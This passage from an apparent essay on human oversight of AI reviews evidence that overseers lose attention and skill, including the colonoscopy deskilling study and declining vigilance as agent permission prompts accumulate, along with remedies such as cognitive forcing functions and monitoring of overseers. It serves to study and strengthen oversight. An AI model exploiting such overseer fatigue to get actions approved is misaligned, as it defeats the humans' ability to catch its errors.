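Some claims in this position paper are better supported than others. There is good evidence that attention fades within a session, including Anthropic's finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands as permission prompts accumulated. It is harder to show that people lose the underlying skill, because that requires measuring the same people without the AI before and after they get used to it. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working.

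The best-known field study of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die of it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*.

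The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the figures:

| Examinations without AI | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later examinations, 39 more than they did. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

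The study cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients or the time of year might explain part of the difference. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a later trial based on Norway's national register, still calls the evidence scarce on whether these tools improve doctors' skills or erode them. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to get noticeably worse at something they had done thousands of times, so they may have lost a habit of attention more than a skill, and a habit might be quicker to restore.

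### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's advice, or at least before they see its reasons. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several "cognitive forcing functions", such as a compulsory wait before the explanation appears. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results, people accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to reject the versions that help people most.

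Whether friction is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose friction makes the engineers in the first example accept 70% of right proposals instead of 80%, and 30% of wrong ones instead of 50%. They then make 70 correct decisions instead of 71. But if accepting a wrong proposal loses five times what accepting a right one gains, their net result improves from 56 − 75 = −19 to 49 − 45 = 4.

Milder warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. It tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words a model was unsure of, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some versions, people became more confident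 after relying on the AI badly. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that the highlighting and the hints often slowed people down.

Sources also slowed people down in the 2025 experiment with questions of fact. They cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation, but raised the time people spent on a wrong answer from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. The extra half minute is easy to justify for one important decision but harder to justify across a thousand small ones.

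For the longer term, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers between tasks, enforced breaks, and regular practice without AI, but they report no measured effects for these remedies. Breaks would help with tiredness more than with lost skill. Simply alternating between working with and without AI may not be enough either. In the Polish study, doctors did about 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after it arrived, and their detection rate still fell. Practice might work better if someone tells the doctors what they missed, but that needs testing.

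Since remedies work unevenly, an institution has to measure how well its own overseers perform. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar of specialists, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest tracking how often overseers detect and override faulty outputs, and comparing interfaces. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving overseers a break or retraining when they miss test errors. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees instead of supporting them.

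### Experiments need an answer key

Measuring how wisely people rely on AI requires knowing the right answers. The researchers knew which exit led out of the maze and which beer reviews were positive, and the participants could usually have worked out the answers with more time. Nobody knows the right answers for the mosquito plan, so nobody can count how often the health minister accepts right advice about it and rejects wrong advice.

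The exam problems come closest to her situation, since most participants could not have solved them. Participants still did somewhat better than chance, which suggests that people can learn something from reasoning they could not have produced. But they had studied physics and chemistry at school, so the steps used concepts they knew. Fok and Weld cite research on human groups, in which a member with the right answer can reliably convince the others only under certain conditions, one of which is that the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. A proposal that depends on concepts nobody has would not meet that condition.

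Some of the findings probably still apply to such proposals. People felt that they understood and accepted wrong answers, even when they could have found the mistake. They have no reason to trust that feeling more when they cannot find it. The manager and the minister should therefore not treat a satisfying explanation as evidence that a plan is good. The maze experiments also suggest that they will check more if checking is easy, so designers could separate the parts of a plan that people can test and make those tests quick. The percentages are much less likely to apply, because how often people catch a planted mistake in a beer review is almost no help in predicting how often a minister would catch one in a plan for an ecosystem.

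People should sometimes stay involved even when the machine is better on average, because they may catch problems that the average doesn't show. A high average can reflect the wrong goal, as with the hospital's waiting times, or hide rare failures, as with KataGo's rings.

Researchers could get closer to the real problem by using AI-written proofs that a proof checker has already judged. They could give mathematicians from other fields a mix of valid and subtly broken proofs and see which displays help them tell the difference. The researchers would know which proofs were valid even though the participants could not follow the reasoning. However, a plan for a river basin can fail in ways that a proof cannot.
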